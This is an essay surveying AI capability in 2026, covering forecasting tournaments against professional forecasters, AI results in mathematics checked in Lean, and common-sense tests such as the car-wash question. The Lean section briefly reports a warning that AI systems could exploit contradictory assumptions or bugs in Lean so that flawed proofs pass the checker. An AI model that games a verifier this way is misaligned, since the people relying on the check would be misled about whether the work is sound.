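The spring 2026 season ran from January to April. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions that counted. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Bots answered during the last hour and a half. Metaculus chose its team of ten bots by their results on the remaining questions, so that luck on the 99 couldn't help a bot onto the team. It then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for probabilities and the average for curves.

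Questions were binary (for example, whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March), numeric (the average US petrol price in April) or multiple-choice (where March would rank among the warmest on record). The table compares the spring scores with those from the second quarter of 2025, the previous season with professionals. Positive scores mean the bots did better, and the number of questions is in brackets.

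| Format | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 (55) | −2.51 (63) | +12.3 |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21) | +3.47 (21) | +26.7 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17) | −5.02 (9) | +27.9 |
| All | −20.03 (93) | −1.25 (99) | +18.8 |

(The spring season had 27 numeric questions, but the +3.47 appears to cover only the 21 whose answers could take any value in a range.)

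On binary questions, a score of −14.8 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 14% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026, the gap was about 2.5%.

The spring samples are far too small to show that AI does best with numbers, even though the bots were ahead only on numeric questions. The overall margin of error implies that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If numeric questions varied as much as the rest, an average over 21 of them would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the observed +3.47 would be consistent with a true score of zero. The gap between numeric and binary questions could easily be due to chance as well.

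The results from 2025 are harder to reconcile with the idea that a numerical format in itself suits AI systems. Metaculus found the bots well behind on numeric questions that season, by more than chance is likely to explain, and they scored lower on those than on binary questions. The improvement since then is probably real, because a rise of 26.7 points is more than two and a half times its standard error on the same rough assumptions. But the bots improved just as much on multiple-choice questions, which suggests the main causes had little to do with numbers.

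ForecastBench and FutureEval also differ in how their questions involve numbers. A ForecastBench dataset question is about a number with a long published history, but the answer is a probability. A FutureEval numeric question requires a probability distribution over possible numbers, and its subject may have little history. For example, a forecast of Tesla's worldwide deliveries in the first quarter of 2026 depends on a few earlier quarters and a great deal of news. The advantage the ForecastBench organizers expected comes from a long history of data, which a question can lack even if its answer is a quantity rather than a probability.

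### Errors in the form, and advantages from it

Some of the bots' losses in 2025 came from technical errors rather than poor predictions. One developer's biggest loss came from getting the units wrong on a question about millions. Another found that about 30% of individual attempts at numeric and multiple-choice questions failed, often because the percentiles weren't in increasing order. For example, a model might give 25.3 as the 90th percentile after giving 27.9 as a lower one. A fault in widely shared code also caused multiple-choice answers to be misread, and Metaculus had to relaunch eight questions.

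Three of the ten bots on the 2025 team were Metaculus's own, and their instructions didn't mention the upper and lower limits of the range. The spring 2026 team included none of Metaculus's bots. The winner that season, GreeneiBot2, builds its curves with special-purpose code and checks them against the site's rules before submitting. Better models surely helped too, but nobody has separated their effect from that of submitting forecasts in the correct format.

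Other features of the site help bots. It rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots escape the penalty for their very worst answers. (People can't submit such forecasts either, but they are less likely to try.)

Bots have a subtler advantage on questions whose answers must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. Some developers had their bots put all the probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers, a shape that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". If each spike is a tenth as wide as the gap between whole numbers, the curve is ten times as high at the true answer, even though the bot knows nothing more about aircraft. People can hardly do the same, because they have to draw the curve by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus notices such questions, it converts them to a format where the trick doesn't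 work, but any it missed would inflate the bots' scores.

### Base rates and cheap research

Most things that people ask forecasters about don't happen. In spring 2026, 67% of FutureEval's binary questions resolved to No, and in the second quarter of 2025 the share was 80%. Someone who knew only the 80% figure and always answered 20% would have had a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% (lower is better). Metaculus reminds its own bots in their instructions that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Models don't always do this unprompted, and one developer described a bias towards Yes as a major issue.

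Finding a base rate for a particular question takes more work, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, sees this work as AI's main advantage. De Neufville, an experienced forecaster who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He still thinks the models' judgment is generally worse, but he now believes that people often use judgment as a shortcut because the proper analysis would take too long. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

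If he is right, the line between data questions and judgment questions depends partly on how much work the research takes. A question about an Ethiopian election calls for judgment when nobody has time to read the returns, and becomes mostly a data question when a program can read them all. Experiments comparing formulas with judges gave both sides the same facts, but much of a tournament consists of finding them. This fits what several bot developers told Metaculus, that the quality of research was the bottleneck. One wrote in 2025 that reasoning was no longer hard to get right but complete and accurate information was. These are impressions, since few of the developers had tested one version of a bot against another.

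The ease with which AI systems do research can't fully explain their forecasting performance. A thorough search finds comparable cases only if they exist, and the forecaster still has to judge which ones are truly comparable. De Neufville says that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that other forecasters would make, though people make these mistakes too.

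### The summer season and the choice of human baseline

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reported an even closer contest. The bot team scored −0.26 against the professionals. If the two sides were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear 93.5% of the time. The change from −1.25 in spring was also well within what chance could produce, so it doesn't show that the bots were still gaining.

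An average near zero can hide differences in how often each side wins and by how much. In spring 2026, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Two equally skilled sides would rarely produce a split that uneven over 99 questions. The professionals may therefore have been slightly better on a typical question but lost that lead on a few bad misses, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily.

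People are further ahead when forecasters are ranked individually. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining forecasts helped the bots more than the professionals' individual ranks would suggest, but only when the team was limited to the best bots. The top ten bots together scored −0.26 in summer, while all 274 together scored −12.08, because adding weak bots brings in more error than averaging removes.

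By 2025 the professionals had AI tools to speed up their research, though they told Metaculus that learning to work as a team had helped them more. FutureEval therefore compares AI alone with skilled people who can use AI, and their nearly equal results mean that the people's contribution to accuracy had become hard to detect.

A bot's rank against the public depends heavily on which forecasters are counted. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone, according to Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026*. That put it in the top 3%, but most participants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who forecast more than three-quarters of them, the bot was also 33rd, which is below the middle. Preseen's more specialized system came third in the same contest.

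### Questions with an "if", and questions about AI

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions about whether something will happen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on those questions, and asks how far the skill extends. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, for instance how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November, the institute's researchers thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

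Conditional questions are harder both to answer and to learn from. If the condition never comes true, nobody can score the forecast. Even when it does, one outcome can't show what would have happened otherwise. The Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. Unlike real politics, the game has fixed rules and allows unlimited repetition, but doing well in it doesn't necessarily mean doing well outside it.

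According to Alexander, human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Alexander's example is a forecast from the summer of 2026, when leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. The historical base rate was little help because it came from years when only people were working on these problems.

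## Mathematics: from arithmetic errors to solved research problems

Multiplication follows exact rules, yet language models did it badly for years. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a test of five-digit multiplication in which two general-purpose OpenAI models got 5.43% and 6.64% of the answers right. MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic exercises, got 85.16% right, still short of the 100% a pocket calculator would get. Three years later, language models were helping to prove theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than a century.

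### Why multiplication was hard

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a few characters long. A model might receive 47323 as the chunks 473 and 23. Here 473 stands for 47,300, but in 473230 the same chunk stands for 473,000. The model has to infer each chunk's value from the number of digits that follow it, whereas a calculator stores every digit in its proper place.

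The order in which a model writes digits causes more trouble. Carries move from right to left, so the school method starts with the units, but a model writes the leading digit first. In Marcus's example, 47,323 × 19,223 = 909,690,029, a rough estimate gives the first digit, and multiplying the two final 3s gives the last. The 9 in the middle depends on five separate products, which add up to 53, plus 6 carried from the right. That makes 59, so the digit is 9 and 5 carries to the next column. Finding the 6 means working through the four columns to the right first.

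A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers a multiplication problem immediately, it has to work out the products and carries within that computation, without writing down partial results.

MathGLM was trained on long expressions broken into single operations, but each multiplication counted as one operation, however long the numbers were. Its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, concluded that the model was generalizing from similar examples and had not learned the multiplication procedure. A version with 500 million parameters scored 83.45%, and one four times as large scored less than two points higher, which supports his conclusion.

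He also concluded that language models on their own would make no further progress, though some kind of hybrid might work. He was right about hybrids, since a model that can run code can write a one-line program for the calculation and have the computer carry out the exact procedure. But written reasoning helped even without a calculator. A model can write that 47,323 × 19,000 is 899,137,000 and that 47,323 × 223 is 10,553,029, then add the two. Each line is a smaller problem that the model can split further, and the text serves as scratch paper. Training on checkable answers strengthened such habits.

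Language models improved at this task when they gained ways to carry out a known procedure exactly, as a calculator does. The task was just as numerical before these changes, and neural networks have no natural advantage with digits.

### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In the summer of 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, their record on research problems was modest. By late May, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist could have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work, but no specialist covers that many areas.

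FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, shows most clearly how fast the models have improved. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. In January 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the models could solve problems at roughly contest level, a view that the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called obsolete by May.

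A group of mathematicians organized First Proof because benchmarks with definite answers can miss much of what mathematicians do. AI systems must write complete proofs for research-level problems that working mathematicians supply. In a pilot round in February, OpenAI solved about five of the ten problems with an internal model. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* notes that OpenAI gave the model no proof strategies, but experts reviewed its outputs and asked it to expand on some answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the week's work a "chaotic sprint".

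The June round had stricter rules and admitted only models available to the public, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro entered, along with three systems from university groups. Paid experts spent two days at Harvard grading the proofs, and passed those that a journal would accept with minor revisions. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The best entry, built by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus around the same model, solved six or seven. The scores are ranges because some proofs were borderline. An AI system solved one problem with a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

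By then a model had already solved a famous problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane, and conjectured a limit. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that exceed it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the model did so in response to a simple query. Quanta Magazine (2026) described the method as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. People substantially improved the result within weeks.

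*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI released in August, presents solutions to problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000, according to an OpenAI announcement that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, took this to be the cost of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many problems it spent similar sums on without success. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the system solves most of the problems it attempts or only one in a hundred. AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems are more informative about its success rate because the team counted its failures.

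On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved before. The controversy concerned a rival proof by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and OpenAI denied all the allegations about the origins of its own proof. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

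The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is never far off. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

### What Lean checks

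Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. A mathematician writing for colleagues may call a step obvious, but Lean's checker rejects a proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the podcast The Peterman Post that the program that does the final checking is small, and that people can export a proof and run it through checkers written by others. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the Riemann proof within a day, and every step passed. A false step could have survived only if all those programs had undetected bugs.

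Lean proofs used to take people enormous effort, though some of it is reusable because each theorem joins a shared library that later proofs can draw on. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop that spent five eight-hour days on the remaining pieces of the prime number theorem, a result nearly a century old by the Foundation's count. AI has since removed most of the labour. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, said in September that nobody needs to write Lean by hand any more, and that Anthropic's complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had "hardly caused a stir". Researchers had also begun to use Lean proofs as time stamps, to establish who had a result first before anyone wrote a readable version.

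Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so experts still have to compare the theorem in the code with the one they care about, as Yates (2026) explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of Alpöge's announcement. For example, no whole number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, so Lean will accept any claim about every such number. Rute (2025) warned on a forum for Lean users that AI systems could exploit such contradictory assumptions, or even bugs in Lean, though these cases had been rare. Authors can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, and Rute estimated that each one makes a result twice as hard to trust.

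Reading a theorem's statement takes far less work than reading 17 million lines of proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library, endorsed the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis the day after it was announced, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Expert review of an ordinary proof takes half a year or more.

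### Do language models favour counterexamples?

A few days after OpenAI's ten August results, Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that nearly all the most famous AI successes were counterexamples. The unit distance result gives arrangements of points that exceed Erdős's limit. One of the ten August results concerns the multicolour Ramsey numbers. Suppose each pair of guests at a party is assigned one of k colours. The Ramsey number is the smallest party size at which some three guests must have the same colour for all three of their pairs. Showing that this number is large requires a colouring of a large party with no such trio. OpenAI's model showed that the number grows faster than exponentially in k.

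"Counterexample" is hard to define because a theorem's logical form doesn't settle whether mathematicians will call it an example. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this means there is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes, so Vinogradov technically proved that N exists. Mathematicians don't call N an example, because the hard part is finding the primes. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that there is a constant c such that, in every dimension n, there are two ways of measuring length that differ by at least c times n. The logical form is almost the same, but mathematicians would call Gluskin's result an example, because the hard part was finding the two ways of measuring.

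An object counts as a counterexample only if people had good reason to believe it couldn't exist. Gowers had once worked on an equivalent version of the Ramsey problem and weakly expected the answer OpenAI's model found, so for him it was an example rather than a counterexample.

Proving a theorem can also involve searching for an object. To show that property P implies property Q, a mathematician often looks for a property R that follows from P and implies Q. A system that is especially good at finding objects should therefore be good at proving theorems too. Gowers suspects that the models' main strengths are knowing a great deal of mathematics and making many attempts very quickly. If so, they would do best on problems that can be solved by trying many fairly ordinary ideas, while people would, for now, remain better at problems that require going deeper and deeper into a single question.

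His evidence is mostly that experts were often amazed at first, then decided that a specialist given the right small hint would have found the same solution. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, describes the results similarly in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026), sorting them into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Hindsight weakens this evidence, since many solutions look easy once the hint is known. The unit distance proof also doesn't fit the pattern well, because its main idea came from a distant field.

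Gowers thought the models lacked a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* summarizes his argument. He lists eight ways to find an example. Some, such as trying standard objects one after another or choosing one at random, are more likely to succeed with many attempts. Others, such as leaving parts of the object undecided until the proof requires them, take judgment about which direction to pursue. When Gowers worked with GPT-5.6 Pro on open problems, it often reported that it had reduced the question to a narrower one. These reports sounded promising at first, but less so after five of them had led to no visible progress.

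Gowers offers two reasons for this. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training text contains little about when to give up on an idea. And a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning what to skip. He suggests penalizing models in training for exploring too many dead ends. He would consider the hurdle cleared if a model produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. That proof used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying.

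The major results since then are a test of his observation.

| Result (2026) | What it required |
|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture is false (May) | A counterexample: arrangements of points |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers grow very fast (August) | An example: colourings with no one-coloured trio |
| More than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line (August) | A theorem |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down (September) | An example: a flow that breaks down |
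| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (October) | A counterexample: a faster method for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem |
| Multiplying large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps (November) | An example (a fast method) and a theorem (no method is faster) |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false (November) | A counterexample: high-dimensional solids with no short path between some corners |
| Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | A theorem |

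Examples and counterexamples still make up most of the list. The Navier–Stokes entry belongs with them because the prize problem concerns what can happen when the outside force on the fluid is smooth, as Quanta Magazine explains, and a single breakdown under such a force settles it. But the claim that the strongest theorems lag behind the strongest counterexamples stopped being true in November, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and its proof had to cover every zero. Gowers had expected his account to become outdated quickly. He had also reasoned that if models were better than people at all of mathematics, their speed would have produced a flood of results, and less than three months later OpenAI released its 706 results.

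Gowers's explanation in terms of search has held up better. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but made progress on a related question, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. All 650 ideas from its first round failed. In the second, about 60 copies of the model worked in parallel and downloaded 54 papers. The result is a theorem, but Claude reached it by the kind of search Gowers describes.

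The full proof in November had more human direction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Alpöge seems to have supplied much of the sense of which approaches were promising. Whether the proof passes Gowers's cap-set test is unknown, because nobody has yet extracted its main ideas from the code. People might also have proved the result without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof unaided, which mathematicians were still examining in late November.

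### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but argue that a solution is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then spend years simplifying until students could learn it. If companies mass-produce true-or-false answers, the solutions may come without the insight. The medallists also object to rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

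*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) illustrates their point well. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next are 6 and 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He got nowhere with Fermat, but finding the pattern himself helped him understand the subject much better when he later studied it at school. He would have missed that benefit if a machine had given him the proof.

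He didn't sign because he thinks the letter presents one mathematical temperament as the correct one. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others seek understanding to solve problems, and he counts himself in the group the letter could seem to criticize.

Two other replies appeared in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb, so building on machine proofs would extend an old practice. His employer has an interest in the matter, but his example is fair. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but also criticizes the profession. He argues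 that universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming extremely efficient at producing them.

The medallists' point matters for measuring AI's abilities. A person who proves a deep theorem nearly always understands the surrounding theory, so the proof is good evidence of many other abilities. That inference comes from experience with people, and it may fail for a system that reaches proofs in another way. The evidence so far is mixed. The unit distance proof contained ideas people could use, since related techniques had solved other important problems within days. The Riemann proof has not yet provided any. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change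 Everything*).

Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, reported in August that in his everyday work, models sped up programming and literature searches, which had never taken much of his time. He said 2026 was the first year in which they had, on balance, improved his understanding of mathematics, and that the effect was still relatively small.

### Formality, checking or volume of search

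Formal symbols alone can't explain the success, because multiplication was as formal in 2023 as it is now. The models also don't need to work in a formal language. For the ten August results, OpenAI's model first found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with its help, and the model translated them into Lean only afterwards. In First Proof, people graded the answers.

The 650 failed ideas show that making many attempts matters a great deal, but it helps only if something separates the good attempts from the bad, as in the earlier calculation of search with a checker. In the June round of First Proof, the models produced large amounts of worthless text along with their correct proofs. The best entry was built on ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and could consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck. It solved about two more problems than ChatGPT-5.5 Pro did alone. This hints that checking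 and persistence help, but there were only ten problems, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Search also needs a stock of ideas worth trying. In *Mathematics and AI*, Leslie Ann Goldberg, an Oxford computer scientist, calls this a key ingredient (Goldberg, 2026). The models have absorbed the whole written record of mathematics, which no person can do. By September, a model given a single prompt to keep trying, check its work and produce a Lean proof could solve some problems that she had been unable to solve. This kind of knowledge has little to do with numbers, and models have it in law and history too, so it can't explain why progress was so much faster in mathematics than in those fields.

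Besides its uses in training and search, checkability lets people accept a result whose proof nobody has read. Without Lean, a 17-million-line proof would have been useless, because no group of referees could have finished checking it. Formality helps mainly by making such checks possible. A thousand-line Lean file settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's, according to a mathematician's account reposted as *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*.

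The best evidence comes from comparing tasks within mathematics, which share the same symbols and background knowledge. Models have advanced furthest at writing proofs, which a program can check. They have been weaker at explaining a proof or judging which approach is worth another month of work, which no program can grade. In the Riemann work, the proof passed every checker, but the explanation's own author found it unreadable.

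A weakness of this comparison is that successes a program can check are also easier to notice and count than others, such as good explanations. Gowers's account of why models don't know when to abandon an idea also suggests a rival explanation: few dead ends are recorded, so models have few examples to learn from, whether or not the work can be checked. His proposed remedy, a penalty for dead ends, could help separate the two explanations. A developer can count the dead ends in an attempt automatically, so if checkability is what matters, models trained with this penalty should soon learn when to abandon an idea, even though mathematicians never wrote down how they do it.

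## Tests of transfer and common sense

A long record of correct answers, even in mathematics, doesn't show how a system arrived at them. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans usually failed. The horse had been watching the questioners, who moved slightly without meaning to when he reached the right number. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell treats the horse as a cautionary tale for AI research.

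In a controlled test like Pfungst's, the researcher changes one feature of a question, such as the wording, an irrelevant detail or an unstated purpose, but keeps the required reasoning the same. The kiwi problem, for example, included a remark about five small fruit that doesn't affect the sum. If accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, the answers depended on the changed feature. The researcher also needs scores on the original questions, because a low score on the altered ones might only mean that the questions were hard. Giving people both versions helps show whether the change makes the question harder for them too.

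### Altered riddles and rearranged problems

In a classic riddle, a man walks through the rain without a hat or umbrella, but not a single hair gets wet because he is bald. If the question is changed so that his hair gets soaked, the answer is simply that it was raining. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) used this kind of contrast to test nine models. They averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles but only 50.7% on questions that sounded like riddles and had plain answers, treating about half of the plain questions as if they contained a trick. Models that could recite more of the riddles almost word for word also did better on the genuine ones, which suggests that some of their answers came from memory.

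Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized when there was no trick, so the weakness varied among leading models. The results date from June 2026, before GPT-6 and its rivals came out, so they can't show whether the gap persists in those models.

Changing the form of a question can also add work. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of mathematics problems and had models restore each problem before solving it. On one arrangement, a small Nemotron model wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right. On another, a Qwen model wrote 13,000 tokens and scored 1%. These results show a real weakness, but not clearly one in mathematics. Because models read text in tokens, they may have failed to restore the problem and never reached the mathematics. Asking them only to restore the text would show whether they failed at that step.

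### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive, and all four said walk. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to this post and reports that online discussion linked it to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of getting a machine to work out which unstated facts matter. Weeraman's question about the repair shop is nearly identical.

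In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, which sells access to AI models. On a single attempt, 11 models correctly said drive. Over ten attempts each, only five were right every time, and 33 were never right. Opper also put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive, a higher rate than all but seven of the models.

Some of the correct answers gave reasons unrelated to needing the car. One response from Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving as the greener choice because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In ten later runs, all of its responses gave the same argument but recommended walking.

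A correct answer can also come from a general preference for driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, checked for this with pairs of questions. Someone who goes to the car wash to have the car cleaned must drive, but someone who goes there to buy a gift card can walk. A model that always answers "drive" gets only the first question right. Their main test has 100 pairs, most with questions that differ by only a word or two. One pair changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. Human raters had to agree on the right answer to both versions before any model received them.

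The score, which Li and colleagues call selectivity, is

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often a model picks the more demanding option (such as driving) when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R is how often it picks that option when the requirement is gone. A model that always says drive scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect one scores 1 − 0 = 1.

| | Picks the demanding option when necessary | Picks it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
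|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on questions where the requirement applies, but it came fourth of ten models on the pairs. Nine of the ten models were less selective than people. The human score is somewhat inflated, though, because the same ratings were used to decide which pairs stayed in the test.

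In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose parameters anyone can download. The right answer is to drive at every distance, because the car has to be there to be washed. But the models' preference for driving rose with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to drive. Six of the seven recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh was right at every distance only because it had little preference for walking anywhere. The need for the car influenced all seven models' answers, but as a factor to be balanced against distance rather than a requirement.

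Models seem especially likely to miss that an object must be at the destination. On a broader set of questions, 14 models averaged 61.5% when something had to be physically present, compared with 82–93% for other hidden requirements, such as the shop offering the service.

Numbers may make such mistakes more likely. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions about plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol station. Each question includes figures that could be used in a calculation, and models fell into the trap more often when there were more figures. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%. Numerical inputs help AI when they contain what the task requires, but here they are a distraction.

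GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went along with the plan anyway on 44% of the questions. Wu and colleagues followed up such cases by asking about the relevant fact without the misleading task, and models often stated it correctly. The researchers conclude that models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. This explanation is convincing where a model had already identified the problem, but it may not explain the cases where a model didn't.

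The scores also don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed, and rewrote many of those it got right to hide the trap better. Their procedure searched for weaknesses, as did the program that discovered KataGo's trouble with rings.

By late 2026 the original question had become a poor test of leading models. Five models could already answer it reliably early in the year, and later models may have been trained on text that included it. In July, Wu and colleagues reported on models that still had the broader weakness. But these studies only cover models up to the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so they don't show how much of the weakness remains in GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

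### Reading a clock

Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, in September 2025. Five people read the 180 clock faces with 89.1% accuracy, while the best of 11 models managed 13.3% (Illingworth, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, 2026). The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*).

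Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives the top model's score as 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. Illingworth put the best score at 66.7% in September 2026. The gap had shrunk from about 76 points to 22 in a year. The human baseline came from only five people, but the gap in 2025 was far too large for that to matter.

Reading a clock takes several steps, and VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* explains that an error in any step can make the answer wrong. At half past three, the minute hand is 180 degrees clockwise from the top and the hour hand, halfway between 3 and 4, is at 105 degrees. A system that mixes up the two hands will read roughly 6:17. Given each hand's angle as a number, the system would need only simple arithmetic to tell the time. Much of the difficulty is probably in getting those numbers from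 the picture, just as Moravec's chess computers depended on a person to type in the moves.

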